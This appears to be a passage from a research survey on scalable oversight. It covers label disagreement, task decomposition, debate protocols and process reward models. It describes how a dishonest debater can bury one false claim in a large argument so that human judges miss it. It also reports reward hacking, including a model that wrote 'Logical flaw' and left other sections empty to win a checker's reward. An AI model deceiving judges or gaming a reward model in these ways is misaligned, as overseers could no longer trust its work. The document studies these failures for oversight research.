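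Shared mistakes make the 94.7% accuracy estimate too optimistic. When two annotators disagree on a two-way label, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 10% of steps, their average accuracy can't exceed 95%, and they reach 95% only if they are right every time they agree. The estimate is almost at this maximum. If they also make the same mistake on 5% of steps, their agreement is still 90%, but their average accuracy falls to 90% and the chance of labelling ten steps correctly falls to about 35%.

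Experts sometimes seem to make the same mistake. In fewer than 1% of cases, the experts working on ProcessBench agreed that every step was correct even though the final answer didn't match the reference answer. Unless the reference answer was wrong, they had all missed an error. Zheng and colleagues found these cases using the reference answers and removed them. If the experts all missed an error in a solution with a correct final answer, nothing would have revealed it.

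Annotators may also be better at recognising correct steps than incorrect ones. Suppose 90% of steps are correct and two annotators approve everything. They agree on every step and are each right 90% of the time, but because they miss every error, their labels can't help a supervisor find any.

Assuming that every step is equally hard can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose two annotators are always right on four solutions out of five and guess at random on the fifth. They agree on 90% of steps, as before, and an annotator has about an 80% chance of labelling all ten steps of a solution correctly, which is better than 58%. But the labels on the hard solutions are worthless, and a majority vote wouldn't improve them. Scalable oversight is mainly for hard solutions, so this could be worse despite the higher average.

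The ProcessBench figures suggest something of this kind. Suppose each expert had the same chance q of departing from the correct label on every faulty Omni-MATH solution, and the mistaken labels never formed a majority. The shares of solutions on which three experts agree after three, four and five attempts would then be in the ratio

1 : 3q : 6q²

Zheng and colleagues found agreement after three experts on 47.8% of the retained solutions and after four on 25.6%. If every expert had the same chance q of departing from the common label on every solution, these figures would make q about 0.18. About one solution would then have needed a fifth expert for every five on which the first three agreed, but the actual ratio was more than one for every two. The same q predicts that about 4% of solutions would never reach agreement, but the overall discard rate was about 30%. Some solutions must therefore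 have been much harder to label than others.

In REVEAL, disputes were more evenly spread. Answers with any disputed steps had little more than one on average, about as many as if disputes fell at random across all steps. Results from one annotation project therefore can't be used to determine how quickly labelling errors build up in another.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Researchers differ on whether disagreement between labellers is noise to remove or information about the step to keep. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, give a practical reason to avoid disagreement. If people can't determine whether an answer contains an error, researchers can't use that answer to test whether a program detects errors. They designed tasks with objective criteria, such as checking every part of a claim against evidence, and avoided subjective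 ones, such as deciding whether a summary covers the important points.

The tasks people can judge most objectively may be unrepresentative. BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of errors made by Google's PaLM 2 model, uses logical tasks such as sorting words. Annotators have little reason to disagree about a sorting step, because anyone who knows the alphabet can check it. But Kamoi and colleagues point out that sorting words has little in common with most practical uses of language models. High agreement on such a task doesn't show that people would agree about a step in a medical diagnosis or a research argument.

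Jacovi and colleagues instead kept the disputes. They published all five labels for each judgement, with the annotators' reasons and anonymous identifiers, which can help readers tell whether a dispute comes from one careless annotator or from a sentence that several careful people read differently. Jacovi and colleagues still left the disputed answers out of their tests of automatic checkers, because those answers had no single label to score against.

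Whether to take a majority vote or keep every label depends on why the annotators disagree. If one annotator has made an arithmetic mistake, a majority vote will usually remove that label, and keeping it adds nothing useful. In the *Westworld* example, a vote would hide the less popular reading. A supervisor would want to know that the step was ambiguous, and a record that three people accepted it and two didn't is a better warning than the label "correct".

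Filtering by consensus also changes what a benchmark measures. Suppose a checker is right on 80% of the solutions in a benchmark that kept 70% of its original solutions. If the discarded solutions have correct labels, the checker's accuracy on the full set could be from 56% to 86%. It is probably lower than 80% if the solutions that divide experts are also hard for checkers.

A filter that uses AI models can do more damage. In MedPRMBench, a physician's correction to the proposed labels counted only if at least two of three AI models supported it. Otherwise, Zheng, Wang and colleagues dropped the whole case, which removed 1,600 of 14,982 cases. Some of those corrections were probably wrong, but the filter also removes cases in which a physician caught a mistake that the models missed, and someone using human labels to supervise AI needs those cases most. The researchers publish the physicians'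 original annotations and the models' votes, so others can examine how often the physicians were right.

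## Splitting a task so that people can check its parts

Decomposition helps a supervisor only if judgements about the parts combine into a sound judgement of the whole. Usually, someone splits a task into smaller ones, people or models answer or check each one, and someone combines the results, which the supervisor uses to judge the whole. The supervisor never sees most of the underlying material, so a mistake at one stage is often invisible at the next.

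### Where errors enter

Splitting a task can remove information needed for one of its parts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a model summarise novels passage by passage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model didn't have that text and wrote "her hand in marriage". A person checking that summary against the passage alone could reasonably have approved it.

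A sub-answer can also be wrong, or the sub-answers can be right and the combination wrong. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) used decompositions from BREAK to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question was whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The model answered yes for each band and combined the answers correctly, but its final answer was wrong because Deerhunter is an American rock band but not a Christian one. Another question was whether Kwok Kin Pong or Edison Chen was born first. The model correctly found that Kwok was born in 1987 and Chen in 1980, but it still chose Kwok.

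Wei and colleagues sorted 50 such errors. In 40% the mistake spread from an earlier step, and in 18% it arose at the last step. The other 42% were faults in the dataset, as when "Kevin Pollak" was marked wrong because the stored answer was "Kevin Elliot Pollak". So 20 of the 29 real mistakes started before the last step.

A model can answer every sub-question correctly and still combine the answers into a wrong conclusion. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that language models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered all the sub-questions correctly. A supervisor who checked only the sub-answers would have missed all of these errors.

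People also make mistakes when they combine the parts, especially when the parts share a weakness. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and a system is unsafe only if all five are. If their errors are independent, the risk is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five rest on the same assumption and fail together, the risk is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so comparing studies in pairs may not reveal the problem. An AI system could pick out the few studies that matter most, leaving fewer to combine, but the supervisor would then have to trust its choice.

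### Helping a model to answer

Early experiments mostly tested whether human decompositions help a model answer a question, which is easier to measure than whether they help a person check the answer. Wolfson and colleagues ran such a test on 2,765 HotpotQA questions from BREAK. Each system had to find paragraphs in Wikipedia and then answer from them. Their F1 scores, out of 100, measure the word overlap between the system's answer and the stored answer.

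| What the system searched with | What it answered | Found both needed paragraphs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole question | whole question | 46.3% | 43.3 |
| human decomposition | each step in turn | 59.2% | 44.6 |
| human decomposition | whole question | 59.2% | 52.4 |
| model-written decomposition | whole question | 52.5% | 49.3 |

The rise from 43.3 to 52.4 came from better searching. One question asks for the name of the daughter in a sitcom. It identifies the sitcom only as one where the actor who played Professor Sprout in *Harry Potter* played a mother, so a search for the whole question is unlikely to find the right page. With the decomposition, the system searches for the actor first, then the sitcom. Extra searches alone did not help, since a system that searched for each noun phrase in the question scored only 41.2.

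Answering step by step added little overall, but the comparison somewhat favored the baseline. The program couldn't carry out some operations, including the yes/no steps in 9.4% of the questions, and its reading model had not been trained on HotpotQA, while the baseline's had. On chained questions like the one about the sitcom, the program scored 41.9 and the baseline scored 31.0.

Wei and colleagues gave models the relevant text so that they didn't have to search for it. They tried several ways of adding decompositions, including answering the steps in order and marking the question with the types of reasoning it needed. With all the training data, none did better than ordinary training on questions and answers. Answering the steps in order did worse, partly because the training signal reached only the last step. Decompositions helped when there was little or no training data, but ordinary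 training overtook untrained step-by-step answering after 100 to 250 examples for one model and 250 to 500 for another. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models learn to decompose questions implicitly. This is a mixed result for a supervisor, because a model that decomposes a question internally leaves no sub-answers to check.

The skill of the person who writes the steps also matters. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Crowd-Powered Decomposition of Complex User Questions*, Salimzadeh, Gadiraju and colleagues (2022) worked on text-to-SQL, which means translating an ordinary question into a database query. An existing system was right on 30% of complex questions. Its accuracy rose to 59% when crowdworkers split the questions into simpler ones, and to 76% when SQL experts did. The crowdworkers therefore achieved a little under two-thirds of the experts' improvement.

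These systems were weak by current standards, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of how much a human decomposition would help a model today. Even in 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought that complex tasks needed several model calls only because models were not yet capable enough to do them in one, and they worried that end-to-end training would eventually prevail. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite situation, in which models can carry out long software projects but users struggle to specify what they want and check what they get, so tasks are now split because of the person's limits rather than the model's.

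### Tracing a failure to one part

Reppert and colleagues at Ought used decomposition to find out why a system was failing. A developer starts with a simple decomposition, runs it on test cases with known answers, and checks the recorded intermediate results to see which part went wrong. The developer then improves that part, perhaps by splitting it further, and repeats the process.

One task was to read a report of a medical trial and determine whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. The original system picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. It misclassified 14 trials, all of which used a placebo, and each time it had failed to pick the clearest passage. The developers then wrote a new decomposition, based on how they read such papers themselves, in which the system approached the question in two ways. It listed the groups in the trial and checked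 whether any of them received a placebo. It also assessed what each paragraph indicated about placebo use and combined the results.

Accuracy at detecting a placebo rose from 71% to 98% on 48 trials, and accuracy at describing it rose from 25% to 65% on 20. But the records showed that almost all the improvement in detection came from the paragraph route. The other route added little because whenever it found a group that seemed to have received a placebo, it also found that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, so it reported that the answer was unclear. A simple keyword search also reached 94% on detection, although it described only 10% of the placebos correctly. This is a small case, but it shows that a step people find useful when they solve a problem may not help a model.

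Another task was to report how many participants in each group of a trial had followed the trial's protocol. The original system was right for 53% of 135 groups. In 51 cases it wrongly reported that the paper didn't give this information, and all of these errors came from choosing the wrong paragraph. Given the right passages, the same system was 77% accurate. The developers' best version, which had to find the passages itself, reached 70%.

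The method is good at locating errors, but the developers always had the correct answer, so they knew which outputs to investigate. A supervisor without the answers would have to inspect the records of outputs that looked fine.

### Summarising books piece by piece

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to the situation oversight is concerned with, because their labellers judged summaries of books they had not read. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on, up to three levels above the text. When summarising later passages, it also received the summaries of earlier ones. At each level, labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate or chose the better of two it had written. They judged each summary only against the passage or group of summaries it condensed. Each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much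 if labellers had read whole books.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, write their own summaries and rate the model's. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries were better, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 if chance agreement is 50%. On a seven-point scale, they gave a 6 to more than 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to more than 15%. Some human-written summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model did significantly worse than people.

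The ratings for whole books were also lower than the ratings for any of the smaller tasks. Errors had accumulated from one level to the next, much as label errors do over a long chain of steps. A false statement in a low-level summary becomes part of the source text for the next level, where a labeller has no reason to question it. More training on the upper levels did not solve the problem. Models trained on only the first group of passages and the summary above it did about as well as models trained on the whole tree.

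Moving the boundaries between passages also produced significantly different summaries of the same book, even when nothing else changed. Labellers were not responsible for those boundaries, so judging the parts more carefully would not have corrected a bad one.

A reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it through the lower-level summaries to the original passage. Omissions are harder to trace. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Every labeller could judge every summary correctly and the book's main theme would still be missing from the final one. Newer models can take in a whole novel without splitting it, but a supervisor who has not read the book still needs it split.

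### Small decisions and grading rubrics

Zhou and colleagues use decomposition before the task begins, to help users work out what they want. Someone might ask for a recipe-sharing website without having thought about user accounts or what happens to copied recipes. Their system builds a tree of topics and, for each one, asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the answers to revise the rest of the tree and finally writes a requirements document.

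They compared this with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document without asking any questions. Each score is the share of the intended requirements that the document met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

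The tree did best with all three models, but the headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini compared with free conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the coding tools, the tree's improvement was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and only about 4% for Claude.

There is little evidence about human supervision. In these 37 cases, another AI model played the user and had the full list of intended requirements. Real users seldom have such a list, which is why they need the help. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert for ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. But one person's results can't show how others would do.

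They then trained the system to ask better questions, penalising it when a simulated user answered "don't care". The average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, but the scores fell for business rules (from 0.524 to 0.496) and for non-functional requirements, such as speed and security (from 0.539 to 0.522). Neither topic was in the training, and the falls did not recur when GPT-5 wrote the documents, so they may be noise. Still, a system that learns to avoid questions users don't care about could leave out some that matter.

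The scoring is also a decomposition, in this case of the question of how good a document is:

score = requirements satisfied / all requirements

A list of criteria like this is called a rubric. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI agents can replicate research papers, arranges its criteria in trees, and HealthBench, from the same year, uses criteria written by physicians. Someone has to choose the items, judge each one and decide how much it counts. Two graders who agree on every item can still reach the wrong overall grade if the list or the weights are bad. In the formula above, a missing login system lowers the grade no more than a page that displays badly on a phone. The graders in Zhou and colleagues' study had a complete list because it came from the document that the system was trying to reproduce, but a supervisor writing a rubric for new work has to think of the items first.

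### Sound parts and a false whole

The three tests closest to oversight each had something to check the result against: known answers, people who had read the books, or the intended document. Without such a check, a supervisor has to assume that if the whole result is wrong, someone can find the faulty part. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption often fails.

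The experiments tested debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. A debater divides its case into smaller claims, and the debate moves to one of them, repeating until a claim is simple enough for the judge to settle. This was meant to let a judge trust a huge argument after seeing one path through it, because an honest opponent would steer the debate towards any false claim. People played the debaters and argued about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems were too hard for them to settle alone.

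A dishonest debater could usually construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano believe they could create such arguments for every physics question they studied.

They illustrate the method with formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

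1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so the decomposition is logically valid. Exactly one of them must be false: the first if A is false, or the second if A is true. But an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An annotator who checked 50 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it, and would otherwise accurately label all 50 "correct".

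The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of the tree for two honest arguments about the physics problems, and each already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement between the debaters over a single claim at the end of a branch was between about 100% and 96% confidence. Even this small difference matters, because if 30 independent claims each had a 96% chance of being true, they would all be true only 29% of the time. The judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

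The debaters could write out their whole arguments for someone to check step by step, but only if the arguments are short enough. An honest expert could also object that an argument looks suspicious, but that suspicion may come from experience with many similar problems, which the expert may be unable to turn into steps a layperson can check.

Barnes and Christiano think the problem limits iterated amplification as well as debate. They would trust a large argument only if it were small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

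### Putting probabilities on the parts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

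In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the parts. The prover earns a reward proportional to the gap, but only if it correctly predicted the gap's direction. In the final round, the protocol compares the earlier probability with the human judgement instead.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimator is off by about 0.01. The prover gains very little because it can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong.

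But a dishonest estimator could do the same thing to an honest prover, doubting every subclaim slightly until the whole argument looks weak. To prevent this, the protocol requires the honest prover's argument to be stable, which means that small errors in the parts must have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

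where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To remove the majority, someone would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. In the worst case, a 1/4 chance of error in each favourable study is therefore enough to change the conclusion every time, so ρ = 4. By the same reasoning, an argument whose ten steps must all be right has ρ = 10, since a 10% chance of error in each step is enough if the errors never coincide.

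Training takes more debates when arguments are fragile. The number needed before the prover gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

The main result is that an honest prover can win if it has a stable decomposition and can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The result also shows that an estimator can, on average, compete on roughly equal terms with a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power, even when the prover's argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting arguments when the conditions for an honest prover to win aren't met.

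This protects a supervisor from many false conclusions, but it can also reject true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable. An honest prover therefore loses if it has the correct answer but can support it only with an unstable argument. So the disagreement with Barnes and Christiano is about how many important questions have robust arguments. Arguments based on many noisy experiments may be robust, but mathematical proofs generally aren't, because they can fail at any step. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check.

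The number of subclaims in each round also has to stay small. The estimator must cover every combination of true and false subclaims, which lets it account for subclaims whose truth is correlated but takes a lot of computation. With q subclaims, the bound on this computation grows as q × 2³ᑫ, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million.

The work is entirely theoretical. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it constructs the estimator using the true answers, so training would have to find one another way. The definition of stability in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, which the 2026 revision corrects. The theorem also treats the human judgement in the last round as the truth. If people share a mistaken belief about the claims that reach them, the protocol rewards debaters for agreeing with it.

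## Training step checkers on human and automatic labels

People cannot label every step that AI systems write, so researchers train other models to do it. A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and part of a solution and estimates the probability that the steps so far are correct. Researchers can use human step labels to train a PRM, test it, or do both. Several newer methods train PRMs without human labels, but their developers still use human labels to test them.

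### From step scores to a solution score

Lightman and colleagues took a language model and trained it to predict the human label at the end of each step. In the common version with two labels, y is 1 if the annotator accepted the step and 0 otherwise, q is the model's probability that the step is correct, and training reduces

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

If the annotator accepted a step, the loss is about 0.1 when the model puts the probability at 0.9, and 1.6 when it puts it at 0.2.

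To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to turn each solution's step scores into one number. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is correct, while taking the minimum uses only the weakest step's score, so the two methods can rank solutions differently.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| B | ten steps at 0.93 each | 0.48 | 0.93 |

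Solution A has a doubtful step and B has none, but A has the higher product because each extra step in B lowers B's product. Lightman and colleagues noticed this bias against long solutions, though it had little effect on their results. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

Step scores also show where the first error probably is. If three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the first error is at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability is 0.10 for step 1 and 0.11 for step 3, which leaves 0.16 for no error.

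### Two early comparisons with outcome supervision

Uesato and colleagues trained a PRM on human step labels and an outcome reward model on final answers. The outcome model also gives a score after every step, but it learns to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They used each model to choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the outcome model. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, raters found reasoning errors in 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the outcome model, but the ranges between strict and lenient counting overlapped almost completely.

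The outcome model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, but they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. The comparison was also not entirely clean, because both models had learned from final answers. With only 1,560 human-labelled solutions, they had started the PRM from the trained outcome model.

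A supervisor can use either kind of score to identify which answers to distrust. When the system with the PRM skipped the 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, so the skipped questions accounted for almost nine-tenths of its original errors. The reduction was similar with the outcome model.

Lightman and colleagues got a clearer result in 2023. Their PRM reached its 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. It beat both an outcome model and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote.

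Lightman and colleagues explain the difference from the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues mainly by scale. They had far more step labels, as well as a stronger model and harder problems. Their data suggest that a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues compared. Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to step labels showing where the error is.

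They also name two confounds. They trained the outcome model on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, drawn at random, and the PRM on solutions mostly chosen for being convincing and wrong. Checking final answers also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which may be a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere.

To remove these confounds, they trained smaller models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels. One set of models learned from the large PRM's label for each step, another from its label for each whole solution, and a third only from a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size, followed by the PRM's whole-solution labels. This is good evidence that step labels carry more useful information than solution labels from the same source. But a single model produced all the step labels, so the experiment doesn't show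 how much of the advantage would remain with inconsistent human labellers.

The large PRM also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with matching contents. The model counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and the PRM accepted this. But Bob can return either of two balls of the colour Alice moved, so the correct count is ten.

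### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the human labeller with repeated sampling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) outlines the procedure. A language model, called the completer, receives the solution up to step t and finishes it N times. The estimated value of the step is

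value(t) = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / N

Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations. OmegaPRM, a later method, needs fewer because it uses a binary search. It tests a step near the middle, then searches whichever half should contain the first error, so it tests only about four of the ten steps. The search assumes that a solution that has gone wrong will not recover.

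Developers can convert the value into a label or train a PRM on it directly. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) does the latter, so that steps with values near 0.5, where the sampling is least informative, influence the PRM less.

A step's correctness differs from its chance of leading to the right answer. Most continuations from the garbled step in the face-mask problem would probably still reach the right answer, so the method would label that step correct. A sound step in a hard proof could get a value of zero because the completer can't finish the proof. Zheng and colleagues identify both problems. The labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit solutions by other models. They fail most on hard problems, where models often reach correct answers through faulty steps.

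Small samples add random error. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, trained a PRM to judge a model's reasoning as it writes a test that exposes a bug in a program. They estimate each success rate from eight continuations and, for most steps, accept the step if the rate after it is at least 90% of the rate before it. With eight continuations, any drop fails this rule. For example, a fall from six successes to five leaves only 83% of the earlier rate. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate unchanged at 75%, two separate samples of eight would still show a drop about 39% of the time.

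Gan, Zhang and colleagues reduced such errors by having a second AI model judge every step. They kept a solution only if the two methods agreed on all its steps, which left 23,100 of 55,200.

### Finding the first error

The ability to choose a good solution and the ability to find a mistake can come apart, so researchers measure them separately. On ProcessBench, the benchmark in which experts marked the first error, Zheng and colleagues score a checker by

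F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds the exact step the experts marked, and b is the share of sound solutions it passes. A checker that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0. A checker that finds 40% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions has an F1 of about 55%.

The Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 31.5 across the four sources of problems. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K that averaged 56.5. It also scored higher on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, with 44.3 against 23.8. They take this as evidence for human labels, but the PRMs also differ in their underlying models. Skywork-PRM-7B, which starts from the same family of mathematical models as the PRM800K checker, averaged 42.1, so the underlying model may account for part of the gap.

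*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by the same Qwen team at Alibaba, has a better comparison. Labels from sampled continuations produced a worse PRM than labels from an AI judge or from people. The researchers then applied both automatic methods to 860,000 samples and kept the roughly 40% where the two placed the error at the same step. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, but only about as well as one trained on the judge's labels alone. Filtering the judge's labels with sampling therefore made the dataset smaller without making the PRM clearly better at finding errors.

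### Training with few or no step labels

By 2026, developers could train a useful PRM without step labels or even correct answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, place a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. They then read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. A guess that the first error is at step j scores

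S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over the steps t before j

This is the logarithm of the first-error calculation above, with an ordinary language model supplying the probabilities. The model scores several solutions in one sequence, so the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. The PRM learns to choose error locations with high joint scores. The method can favour giving every solution the same label, which the researchers had to correct for.

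Their PRM averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, while the same language model averaged 37.2 when it scored each solution separately. That is a large improvement without any labels, but still below the 56.5 of the smaller model trained on PRM800K.

Other developers learn step scores from final answers. To do this, they have to assume something about how a mistake affects later steps. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), as in the labels of Uesato and colleagues, everything after an error counts as incorrect. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, let a solution recover. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks reasoning which was valid, and β, that it repairs reasoning which was not. If g is the probability that the reasoning is valid, then

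g(t) = g(t−1) × (1 − α) + (1 − g(t−1)) × β

Suppose g is 0.9 after the first step. A second step with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.19. If the model then corrects its mistake in a third step with α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, g rises to 0.74. Because each value of g depends on the one before, a label on the final answer also trains the estimates for earlier steps.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues trained this PRM on a fifth of PRM800K, on outcome labels, and on both. The last three columns show accuracy when using the PRM's scores to choose among sampled solutions, to guide a search step by step, and to train another model.

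| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Choosing | Searching | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

They conclude that human annotation remains important for judging steps in detail. Adding human labels to outcome labels raised the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points and the score for choosing among solutions by 0.2. But adding outcome labels to human labels also raised the ProcessBench score, by 7.5 points, and checkers trained on either kind alone scored about the same. These results are better evidence that the two kinds of label complement each other than that human labels are superior. The outcome labels also reflected more than a check of final answers, because an AI judge had helped to filter them.

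### Current scores

ProcessBench was still in use in late 2026, but recent results mostly concern small models. In October, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reported that two general models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, found the first error in 52% and 49% of faulty solutions to grade-school problems, but in only 33% and 32% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Guessing from a step's position alone could reach 22.5% on Omni-MATH.

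These figures greatly understate what AI can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues asked it to find the first error. Unlike an ordinary PRM, which scores each step immediately, o1-mini can reason at length before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than o1-mini, so they may well be close to the limit of what this benchmark can measure.

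According to *GPRM* (2026), the newer benchmark PRMBench requires a checker to find every wrong step, not just the first. VisualProcessBench, also newer, covers problems with images and has 26,950 human step labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that a standard PRM scored 59.8 out of 100 on VisualProcessBench. This score is calculated over individual steps, so it isn't comparable with a ProcessBench score.

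### When a better error finder makes little difference

A PRM that locates errors well may be no better at choosing answers. Gadetsky and colleagues used ten PRMs from various developers, including their own, to choose among eight solutions that a math language model generated for each problem. Average accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%. The Math-Shepherd PRM and the one trained on PRM800K tied at 60.4%, although their ProcessBench scores differed by 25 points.

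A checker has little to choose between when it is given eight solutions from a fairly strong model, whereas Lightman and colleagues had 1,860 solutions per problem. A perfect checker would have reached only 69.1% here. Even so, these results give a developer who only wants better answers little reason to pay for human labels. But a supervisor can't use this kind of test to find out which step is wrong, so the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy.

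A PRM's weaknesses matter more when another model is trained on its scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model can therefore learn to exploit a weakness in the PRM instead of reasoning better, which is known as reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues cite work that identifies reward hacking as a central difficulty with PRMs, including the report on DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model trained on outcomes that a program can verify.

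Human labels did not prevent exploitation in these experiments. A process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K's labels failed within 50 rounds of training one 7-billion-parameter model, while the unsupervised PRM did not fail during the run. With a different model, both eventually failed. The cause of the difference is still unclear, but a PRM can evidently imitate human judgement on ordinary solutions and still be easy to exploit.

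When Gan, Zhang and colleagues rewarded every response using their process reward model (PRM), their model learned to write "Logical flaw" under the bug analysis heading and leave the other sections empty. They fixed this by using the PRM's score only for tests that, when run, exposed the bug and predicted the right output. The share of fully successful tests rose from 23.3% to 27.7%. The fix needs a reliable way to check the outcome, which is often missing in the work that scalable oversight is meant for.

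### Auditing machine labels

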